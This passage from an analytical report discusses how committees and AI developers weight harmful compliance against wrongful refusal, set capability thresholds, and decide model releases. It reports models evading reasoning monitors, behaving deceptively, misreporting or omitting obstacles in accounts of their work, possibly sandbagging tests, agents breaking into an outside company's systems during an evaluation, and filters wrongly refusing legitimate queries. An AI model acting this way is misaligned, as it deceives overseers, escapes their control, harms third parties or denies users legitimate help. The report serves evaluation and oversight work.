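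Intervals can therefore represent the pattern that Raz and Chang describe, though not the reasons for it. They don't help with a member who refuses any trade-off. Widening her interval would imply that she would accept the trade-off for a large enough gain, so a threshold may express her view better.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' criticism applies most strongly to a committee that collects weights without asking for reasons. The hospital can use the duties of a medical assistant to choose its objectives, rule out some trades, and give better reasons for its weights. But when the duty to be careful conflicts with the duty to be helpful, the committee still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

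### A way to test the hospital's weights

Agreement within one method is weak evidence, since a person can repeat the same bias consistently. Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had 200 people weight attributes for choosing a nuclear waste site by four methods, and checked agreement between the methods separately from consistency within each. The hospital can do something similar on a smaller scale:

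1. **Fix the facts.** Give every member the same ranges, definitions and estimates of harm. Members answer alone and in writing.
2. **Use two methods that work differently.** One can be swing weighting. For the other, show pairs of complete imaginary assistants and change one score until the member switches from one to the other.
3. **Use two framings.** One list splits harmful compliance into three lines, and the other splits wrongful refusal. The ranges and the harms covered stay the same.
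4. **Repeat everything after two or three weeks.** Change the order of the questions and don't show the earlier answers. The length of the delay is a judgement. It should be long enough for people to forget their numbers and short enough that the evidence hasn't changed much.
5. **Convert all the answers into exchange rates in raw units**, so that members can compare them.

Suppose one nurse's answers give these rates, in points of wrongful refusal that she would accept to avoid one point of harmful compliance:

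| Method and date | Harmful compliance split | Wrongful refusal split |
|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting, first session | 12 | 6 |
| Choices between assistants, first session | 14 | 11 |
| Swing weighting, three weeks later | 11 | 6 |
| Choices between assistants, three weeks later | 13 | 10 |

Her answers barely change over three weeks, so repeating one method with one list would have made her look very stable. The main problem is the list, which doubles her swing-weighting rate in the first session. Her choices depend less on the list, but they also give harmful compliance more weight, possibly because it is the prominent metric. This is no reason to discard either method. Her provisional interval is 6 to 14.

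What the committee does next depends on why the answers differ:

- **If she misunderstood a question or a range,** the analyst explains it and asks again, keeping the original answer on file.
- **If she has learned something since the first session,** such as how long refused patients wait for a nurse, the later answer replaces the earlier one, and the other members get the same information.
- **If the method or the list made the difference,** the analyst shows her both answers and what each implies for a real pair of assistants, then asks which implication she can defend and why. The analyst shouldn't press her to choose one.
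- **If she still stands by both answers,** the interval stays as it is. Its midpoint, 10, would look precise without being anything she has endorsed.
- **If she rejects the trade itself,** the committee discusses whether that harm needs a threshold.
- **If members' intervals differ from one another,** the committee keeps them separate. An average could hide two firm and opposed views behind a weight that nobody holds.

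With three metrics, each member makes two judgements in each of the eight rounds, or 16 in all. Eight metrics would require 56, which is too many for most committees. In that case, members can weight everything once and repeat only the trades on which the leading options differ. If the same version scores higher at every rate in the interval, the committee can stop. If one version scores higher at a rate of 6 and another at 14, the committee should compare the two directly and record why it chose one, without claiming that the choice followed from the weights.

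## Setting thresholds that other gains cannot offset

A committee member who rejects a trade outright needs a non-compensatory rule, under which no gain on other metrics can make up for the harm. Decision analysts use several such rules, which can lead to different choices among the same three assistants.

### Thresholds, priority orders and vetoes

The simplest rule is to set a threshold for each metric important enough to need one and reject any option that misses a threshold. Suppose the hospital's committee allows at most 5 unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks and is choosing between limits of 4% and 5% for harmful compliance.

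| Version | Harmful compliance | Unauthorised actions | With a 4% limit | With a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4 | Passes | Passes |
| B | 5% | 3 | Fails | Passes |
| C | 3% | 8 | Fails | Fails |

With the 4% limit, only A passes and the committee needs no weights. With the 5% limit, B passes too, so the committee needs a second rule to choose between them. If it chooses the version with fewer wrongful refusals, B wins, with 4% to A's 14%. If it uses its swing weights, A wins by 0.67 to 0.61. With a 1% limit, no version would pass, and the hospital would keep its telephone service or try to make one of the versions safer.

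A strict priority order compares options on the most important metric and uses the next one only to break a tie. If harmful compliance comes first, the order is A, C, B. Exact ties are rare, so the other metrics hardly ever affect the ranking. A version with 1.9% harmful compliance would beat A even if it wrongly refused half of all legitimate requests. Noise can also determine the ranking. If the developer tested each version on 400 requests, the standard error of the difference between A and C is 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the one-point gap that puts A ahead of C.

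The committee could treat gaps of up to one point in harmful compliance as ties and break them by wrongful refusals, but then it may find no winner. For example, three other versions might have harmful compliance of 2%, 3% and 4% and wrongful refusal of 14%, 10% and 6%. The 3% version ties with the 2% version on compliance and beats it on refusals, and the 4% version beats the 3% version in the same way. But the 2% version beats the 4% version, because a two-point gap in compliance is too large to count as a tie.

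Vetoes come from outranking methods, which the French mathematician Bernard Roy began to develop in the 1960s and which compare options in pairs. One option outranks another if the metrics on which it does at least as well carry enough total weight, and if it isn't so much worse on any metric that it triggers a veto. Suppose the committee gives the three metrics equal weight, requires a lead on two of them, and vetoes any option that is more than two points worse on harmful compliance. B leads A on two metrics but is three points worse on harmful compliance, so the veto stops B from outranking A. A leads B on only one metric, so it doesn't outrank B either. Both outrank C, so the committee can drop C.

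Unlike a veto, which depends on the gap between two options, a threshold applies to each option's own score. If all three versions complied with 30% of harmful requests, no veto would apply, but a 4% threshold would reject them all. Vetoes are useful for choosing among acceptable systems, but an overseer needs a threshold to decide whether any system is acceptable.

### What developers' thresholds measure

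The companies that build the most capable models also set thresholds, but mostly for what a model can do rather than how often it fails. A company can usually still release a model that reaches one, but it must first add safeguards that are good enough to make up for the dangerous capability. The model's usefulness can't make up for missing safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks of a model that reaches High before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

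Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can help more capable groups to make novel weapons that could do far more damage. For AI research, Anthropic asks whether its models have doubled the pace of progress and kept it doubled. The pace of research is hard to measure. Suppose coding is 40% of a research team's work and AI halves the time it takes. The whole job then takes 80% as long as before, a speed-up of only 1.25 times, even though every programmer could truthfully report coding twice as fast.

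Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections.

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under it, they set and justify their own criteria for accepting a risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how a developer could do so. The developer always examines four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, it defines tiers of capability, including at least one that its models haven't reached, and lists the safeguards that each tier requires. It adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and goes ahead only if it judges both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable.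 A low risk of manipulation therefore can't offset a high risk of cyberattacks, and several risks that are each just acceptable may be unacceptable together.

The code lets each developer decide what its tiers contain. METR's measurable example for cyber offence is a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, a company would need security that stops most attackers from stealing it. The company would also have to check the identity of customers who want the model's advanced cyber abilities before releasing it. METR presents this as a sketch and warns that the safeguards may not be enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company's practices fit the EU code and California's law.

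### How OpenAI classified and released GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model it had placed there. A model qualifies if it meets either of these conditions:

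- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, at all levels of severity, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI used both benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating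 system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

No test score defines the Critical level. The evidence OpenAI described came from browsers and an operating system, so the company had to judge that success there amounted to success against "many" critical systems. That judgement seems fair, given how much effort goes into defending this kind of software, but benchmark scores alone could not have settled the question.

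The decision to release Astra depended on another judgement, that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. OpenAI gave these results in support:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed cyber requests refused, when the prompts use jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tests in which the model went after nearby security systems instead of doing its task, with production safeguards off | 56% | 0% |

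OpenAI did not give a pass mark for either test. About one jailbreak request in 12 got past Astra's refusals, although OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to catch misuse. Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI took the trend seriously but released the model, noting that Astra was less likely to break security and safety restrictions overall. The framework rules out trading safety for usefulness, but it doesn't stop OpenAI from letting better behaviour make up for weaker monitoring when it decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

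The safeguards also had drawbacks. OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. It warned that its monitoring could stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). With these restrictions in place, OpenAI opened the model to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT customers within days (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)).

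### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

The next version failed on its behaviour rather than on a capability level. OpenAI announced on 28 September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was shelved because it fell short of the bar for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

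NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release even though the model had improved on "laziness", its tendency to give up on hard tasks. OpenAI seems to have applied a non-compensatory rule, at least for a shortfall of this size. However, Jain described safety and alignment as involving a trade-off, and did not say what the threshold was or how far the model fell below it.

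Without a figure, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI held the next model to the same standard. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months later. According to OpenAI's summary of the test results, quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. GPT-6.1 Astra had failed partly because of how it reported on its work. OpenAI's public explanations don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra was much better than GPT-6.1 Astra at this but still worse than GPT-6 Astra, or whether OpenAI accepted a weakness that it had rejected in September.

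### How the thresholds have moved

A company that sets its own thresholds can also relax them. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025. Its framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

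The strongest public criticism of such changes came in July 2026 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies on their safety practices. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". They also found that company frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. The index advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk. It advised OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and noted that outsiders cannot tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent.

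Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason for caution about the grades, but it matters less for the finding that the pledges changed, which anyone can check by comparing the old policies with the new ones.

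Anthropic's argument is serious because a fixed threshold only compares releasing a model with not releasing it, and stopping may prevent little harm if a rival would release something similar a month later. But every company can reason this way. If three developers would each stop only if the other two did, all three carry on, even if each would prefer that everyone stopped. Each company also judges for itself how far ahead it is. A threshold that depends on what competitors do needs an agreement that outsiders can verify, and no such agreement exists. The Future of Life Institute says the companies' own calls for a joint pause don't specify what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide.

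OpenAI made some of its rules stricter in response to an accident rather than a threshold set in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes further changes. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. OpenAI also believes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

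### Near misses, hidden prices and commitments

A committee that has to accept or reject an assistant must choose a cutoff, even if it starts from a weighted score. The exact cutoff is arbitrary, as critics of thresholds often point out, but that objection applies to any yes-or-no decision.

The objection about near misses is stronger. A pass-or-fail rule gives the developer no reason to improve a version that has passed, even one at 3.9%. It also rewards repeated attempts. Suppose B's true rate of harmful compliance is 5%, and the limit is 4%. On one test of 400 requests, B has about a 21% chance of passing by luck. If the developer can run five such tests and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 70%. The overseer can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts beforehand, or by requiring the upper confidence limit, rather than the measured rate, to stay below 4%. It can also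 set an earlier warning level. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Weeks later, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

A threshold also implies an exchange rate between harms without stating it. In the hospital's case, lowering the limit from 5% to 4% removes B and leaves A. If the committee would otherwise have picked B for its fewer wrongful refusals, the stricter limit adds ten percentage points of wrongful refusal for patients and avoids three points of harmful compliance, or about 3.3 points of refusal for each point of compliance avoided. The nurse whose interval ran from 6 to 14 would easily accept this rate, but another member might not. The committee should calculate the rate before adopting the limit, because otherwise it won't know whether its members accept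 the trade-off. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra involve a similar trade-off, and part of the burden falls on security staff whose legitimate work the monitoring interrupts.

A threshold's main advantage is that it limits bargaining. People who set a limit before the results arrive don't know which product it will block. Once a release date is close, almost any failure can look small next to the sales, the improvements elsewhere and the months of work, and with a weighted score, someone can always find another improvement to offset it. This advantage is weak when the people under pressure can also change the limit, as the revisions of 2025 and 2026 show. It is stronger when a regulator sets the limit, or when a company has to notify someone outside before it grants an exception.

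Thresholds also suit harms that are severe and hard to reverse. For ordinary errors, a compensatory rule is often the better choice, because a large gain in speed can justify slightly more misquoted appointment times. It is much harder to say how much convenience would justify helping someone make a biological weapon. But a threshold can't remove the risk altogether. Any useful model has some chance of contributing to a disaster, and a rule that allowed no chance would block every release. Someone still has to decide how much risk to accept.

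How a company writes a threshold affects whether outsiders can check it. They could run METR's eight-hour test themselves, but OpenAI's Critical level depends on the word "many", which people could interpret differently. Numerical thresholds can still be hard to apply. The interval around METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks ran from 5 to 40 hours. If a similar test of hacking skill gave the same result, it would not show whether the model was above or below an eight-hour threshold. A fixed benchmark can also become too easy, as ExploitBench did.

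A model might stay below a threshold by performing worse than it can. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected in adversarial tests. thezvi suspects, without direct proof, that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on some biology tests. OpenAI's biology tests showed little change since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. It is safer to have more than one group run any capability test that a threshold depends on.

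### From a tolerable risk to a threshold

The least arbitrary way to set a limit is to start from the harm people are prepared to tolerate. Suppose the hospital's committee would accept at most 10 dangerous answers to the 800 risky messages expected during the trial. That allows a failure rate of 1.25%, which none of the versions achieves. But if nurses must approve every reply about medicines and they catch three in four errors, B's 40 expected dangerous answers fall to 10 and A's 16 fall to 4, so both versions pass. Setting the limit on harm lets the committee count safeguards like this, which the model's own test score leaves out.

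Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued for applying this method to frontier AI in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They distinguished a risk threshold, which limits the probability of a harm of a given severity, from a capability threshold. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. Aviation regulators require the probability of a catastrophic aircraft system failure to be below about one in a billion per flight hour, and the US nuclear regulator aims for less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung didn't think AI risk estimates were reliable enough to decide releases directly, so they recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They thought regulators ultimately had the most legitimacy to decide how much risk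 is tolerable.

An invented example shows how the derivation works and where it is weak. Suppose a regulator tolerates at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone uses a certain model to carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people. If about 20 groups a year would try, each can have at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of success. The regulator then needs to know which test score corresponds to that chance. If one expert puts the chance for the model at 1 in 20,000 and another at 1 in 2 million, the first estimate is ten times over the limit and the second is ten times under it.

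Later work has tried to make the derivation more systematic. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Siméon Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a company state its tolerance for risk and derive pairs of thresholds from it. One threshold in each pair is a level of danger, such as a score on a hacking benchmark, and the other is how well the safeguards must work once a model reaches that level. OpenAI's decision on Astra had the same structure without the numbers. Its framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't attach a probability to "sufficiently minimise".

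Publishing a probability would let outsiders see how much risk a company considers acceptable and ask whether its pass marks are consistent with that. The estimate behind the probability could still be inaccurate, and a precise figure could give false confidence. If OpenAI had stated how often it would allow Astra's safeguards to fail, readers could judge whether a refusal rate of 91.5% on jailbreak attempts is good enough. Without that limit, they can only tell that it is better than 59%.

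## Trading off harmful answers against wrongful refusals

A company decides a few times a year whether to release a model like Astra, but every assistant needs a standing rule for how readily it refuses ordinary requests. A more cautious assistant helps fewer people do harm but turns away more people with legitimate questions. Developers face this trade-off whenever they retrain a model or adjust a filter.

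### Two error rates and the curve between them

The harmful compliance rate is a share of harmful requests, while the wrongful refusal rate is a share of legitimate ones, so one percentage point of each can stand for very different numbers of people.

Some replies are ambiguous, neither an answer nor a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) includes them in the denominators of both the harmful-answer rate and the wrongful-refusal rate, but not in the numerators. With this method, an assistant that gave only ambiguous replies would score zero on both, so evaluators should also report the share of ambiguous replies.

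A filter typically gives each request a risk score and refuses those above a cutoff. With a lower cutoff, the filter refuses more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones. Plotting the rates of harmful answers and wrongful refusals at every cutoff gives a curve that runs from answering everything to refusing everything. Better engineering can move the whole curve closer to zero on both rates. Choosing a point on the curve requires a judgement about how bad each error is.

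### Choosing a filter setting

Suppose an assistant receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the model refuses nothing without its filter.

| Setting | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests refused | Harmful answers | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Lenient | 20% | 0.5% | 200 | 4,995 |
| Strict | 5% | 2% | 50 | 19,980 |

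The strict setting prevents 150 more harmful answers than the lenient one but causes 14,985 more wrongful refusals, so it is the right choice only if one harmful answer is worse than about 100 wrongful refusals. Compared with having no filter, the lenient setting prevents 800 harmful answers and causes 4,995 wrongful refusals, so it is better than no filter if one harmful answer is worse than about six wrongful refusals.

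The break-even figure depends on p, the share of requests that are harmful:

break-even ratio = (rise in wrongful refusal rate / fall in miss rate) × (1 − p) / p

For these two settings, the first factor is 0.015 / 0.15 = 0.1.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Wrongful refusals per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.9 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.9 |
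| 1 in 2 | 0.1 |

The strict setting looks worthwhile on a test set where half the requests are harmful, but much less so in ordinary traffic. A developer that tunes its filter on such a test set without correcting for the share of harmful requests in real use will probably make the filter too strict.

The same conversion from rates to counts changes the meaning of the hospital's weights. One nurse would accept 6 to 14 percentage points of wrongful refusal to avoid one point of harmful compliance. The hospital expects 800 risky messages among 40,000, so one point of harmful compliance is 8 dangerous answers and one point of wrongful refusal is 392 refusals. Her range means accepting 294 to 686 wrongful refusals of patients to avoid one dangerous answer. She may well stand by that, but the analyst should show her these numbers before using her answer.

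The ratio also has to reflect the severity of the errors that differ between the two settings. The 150 requests that only the strict setting catches may be milder than the 800 that both catch, because a filter tends to miss borderline cases first. Wrongful refusals also vary in severity. If one in 1,000 of the extra refusals kept someone from getting urgent medical advice, the strict setting would cause about 15 such cases.

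### Options that no weighting selects

The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other option dominates. All three filter settings are on it, since switching from one to another reduces one type of error but increases the other. A developer can use weights to choose among options on the frontier, but a weighted sum can't select some of them, whatever the weights.

Three hypothetical assistants score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) for harmlessness and helpfulness. If harmlessness has weight w and helpfulness has weight 1 − w, their totals are w, 0.4 and 1 − w. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the second assistant never has the highest total, even though neither of the others scores higher on both measures. On a graph, it lies below the straight line that joins the other two.

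This doesn't matter if the committee cares only about the total number of errors. A developer could send half its requests to each of the extreme assistants and average (0.5, 0.5), which beats the middle assistant on both counts. But half the requests would then go to an assistant that refuses everything and half to one that answers anything. A committee that wants every conversation to be reasonably safe and reasonably useful has a good reason to prefer the middle assistant, and needs another rule to select it.

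One such rule caps one error and minimises the other. If the committee requires a harmlessness value of at least 0.3 and then picks the most helpful assistant that qualifies, it gets the middle one.

Caps and weights also respond differently when the traffic changes. Suppose a developer allows at most 60 harmful answers per million requests. If 1,000 of those requests are harmful, only the strict setting meets the cap. If harmful requests fell to 100, the lenient setting would let through 20, so the developer could switch to it and refuse fewer people. If they rose to 10,000, even the strict setting would let through 500, and the developer would have to improve the filter or restrict the service. With fixed weights, the developer would still choose one of the settings, however many harmful answers got through.

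Developers can build a cap into training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the problem with a helpfulness score r, a harm score c and a limit d on average harm:

maximise average r, subject to average c ≤ d

The usual way to solve it is to maximise the average of r − λ(c − d), where λ is the weight on harm. Training raises λ while average harm is above the limit and lowers it when harm is below, so the developer chooses the limit and doesn't have to set the weight by hand.

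*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The team asked crowdworkers to rank replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a separate model to predict each ranking. Separating the questions also made the workers agree with one another more often, 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% for a single overall preference. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies on the team's own test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human raters also found the model more helpful.

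The researchers compared their method with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still improved the replies less than the cap did, as judged by GPT-4. This is good evidence that a moving weight is easier to get right than a guessed one. But a fixed weight they didn't test might have matched it, since they tried nothing between 2 and 5, for example.

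The cap also applies only to average harm, so many harmless replies can offset a few very harmful ones. Dai and colleagues wanted to require every reply to be harmless but found that hard to enforce in training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods, including one that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and sets the trade-off while the model generates replies.

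### A small change in weight that drops the safety model

Metric weights can determine which model a developer builds. Model merging combines the parameters of several models that started from the same base. In *SLIM*, Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026) merged eight specialist models, one of them trained for safety. They first tested 36 candidates, which were each specialist alone and every pair merged in equal parts. They scored each candidate by its average over five domains (instruction following, mathematics, coding, translation and safety).

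For Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the 36 candidates was half safety specialist and half instruction-following specialist when all five domains had a weight of 1. When the safety weight fell below about 0.88, the best candidate was a mix of two instruction-following specialists, with no safety specialist. That change lowers safety's share of the total weight from 20% to 18%, and few committees could justify choosing one over the other. With scores from a second set of measurements, the switch came at 0.82.

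The full SLIM method can combine the specialists in any proportion, so the mix changes more gradually. As the safety weight fell from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the safety specialist's share fell from 30% to 13% and then to zero. With Gemma-2-9B, another base model, the best of the 36 candidates left out the safety specialist even at a safety weight of 1.

The safety score counted only refusals of harmful prompts, which rewards models for refusing indiscriminately. Jeong and colleagues tested for this with 940 benign prompts, nearly half of them adversarially worded. SLIM's Llama model refused 16.3% of these prompts, the highest average among 11 methods, and 75.6% of the harmful ones. A rival method that used the same number of tests produced models that refused, on average, 5.0% of the benign prompts and 48.4% of the harmful ones.

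The researchers also calculated a balanced score, the average of the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of benign prompts answered. SLIM scores higher, 79.6 to 71.7. But a balanced score gives the two error rates equal weight, so if one request in 1,000 is harmful, one harmful answer counts as much as 999 wrongful refusals. At that share, if the test rates held in real use, SLIM's model would wrongly refuse about 415 more legitimate requests than its rival for each harmful answer it prevented.

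### Tests of wrongful refusal

Researchers built separate tests for wrongful refusal because tests like SLIM's safety score can't detect it. XSTest, from 2023, includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with many more questions, which language models had generated. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found the classic tests close to saturated on six models.

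Newer tests find many wrongful refusals in narrower settings. On *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that accept audio, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless queries that sounded harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Adding a written description of the background lowered the average refusal rate for every model, so the models' poor use of context seems to be part of the problem.

*RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on prompts about biological research. It also included 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Eight models refused those 15 at least 95% of the time, but seven refused them only 9% to 73% of the time. A model in the lower group may refuse few legitimate questions simply because it rarely refuses anything, and ranking models by wrongful refusals alone would reward that.

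Refusals are also hard to count. Some evaluators search replies for phrases such as "I cannot". *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared this method with an independent judge on 160 replies. The search missed 34 of the 80 refusals, many of which used no standard phrase. Some replies were garbled because the researchers had altered the models' internal workings, so the method may do better on normal replies. An evaluator who relies on such phrases will underestimate wrongful refusals, and will also overestimate harmful compliance if every other reply counts as an answer.

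### What Anthropic's filters cost, and who bears the errors

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports how a safety filter affected refusals in real use. The classifiers are separate models that check conversations for dangerous content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The prototype refused too many harmless queries to be practical. An improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In the company's automated tests, it cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%.

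Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor to the company's earlier classifiers that refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, which the company calls an 87% drop. That comparison probably overstates the gain, because its baseline, a 0.38-point rise in refusals under the older design, came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured a version of the older design again in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found that it refused 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop closer to a third. The figures in that paper also count all refused queries, including any that deserved refusal.

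| Design | Queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per million test attempts | Added computing cost, relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.073% | 18.7 | 100% |
| One classifier that reads requests and replies together | 0.038% | 8.9 | 150% |
| Two-stage design | 0.036% | 8.8 | 28% |
| Final design | 0.050% | 5.1 | 3.5% |

The two-stage design dominates the first two. The final design refuses about 40% more queries than the two-stage design but costs far less to run. It also seems harder to defeat, though the evidence for that is thin. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final design and five in 569,000 on the two-stage design. At the two-stage design's rate, they would have expected fewer than two in 198,000 attempts.

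A refusal rate of 0.05% amounts to 500 refusals per million queries, but these aren't spread evenly across users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the first version of the filter, reports that it wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU and 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder science test. If advanced chemistry made up one query in 1,000, a 26% refusal rate there would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate. Working chemists might therefore find the assistant useless even though most users would never notice the filter.

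Wrongful refusals can do the most harm to people who work on defence. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 94 of 200 requests, including 37 of the 100 that involved harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 89, including 18 that involved harmless sequences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The refusals on dangerous sequences were wrong too, because a screening tool has to examine them.

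Harmful answers often hurt people who never used the assistant, while wrongful refusals mostly hurt users and those who depend on them. The developer faces different harms, such as lost customers, lawsuits and bad publicity, so the ratio it prefers may suit neither group. An overseer should ask for error rates by profession, subject and language as well as the average. When setting the ratio, it should involve people from the groups that a filter refuses most often.

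### Whether a partial answer removes the trade-off

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give responses between a full answer and a refusal. An earlier model, o3, had given full technical details in reply to a neutrally worded question about setting off fireworks, but refused a blunter request for the same information. OpenAI now judges the model's reply during training, rather than the user's apparent intent. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest alternatives.

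OpenAI scores each training reply from 0 to 1 for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), and the reward is their product:

reward = h × s

Multiplying safety and helpfulness scores can select an assistant that a weighted sum can't. If three assistants score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1), the product is 0.16 for the second and zero for the others, while a weighted sum always ranks the first or third highest. But multiplying also gives a completely useless refusal the same reward as a severely harmful answer. OpenAI reduces this problem by counting clear explanations and safe alternatives as helpful, so few refusals should score zero.

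Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with the new approach and one to refuse. An AI model graded four replies to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve good or bad purposes, and about as safe on the rest. Human reviewers also compared the models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30%.

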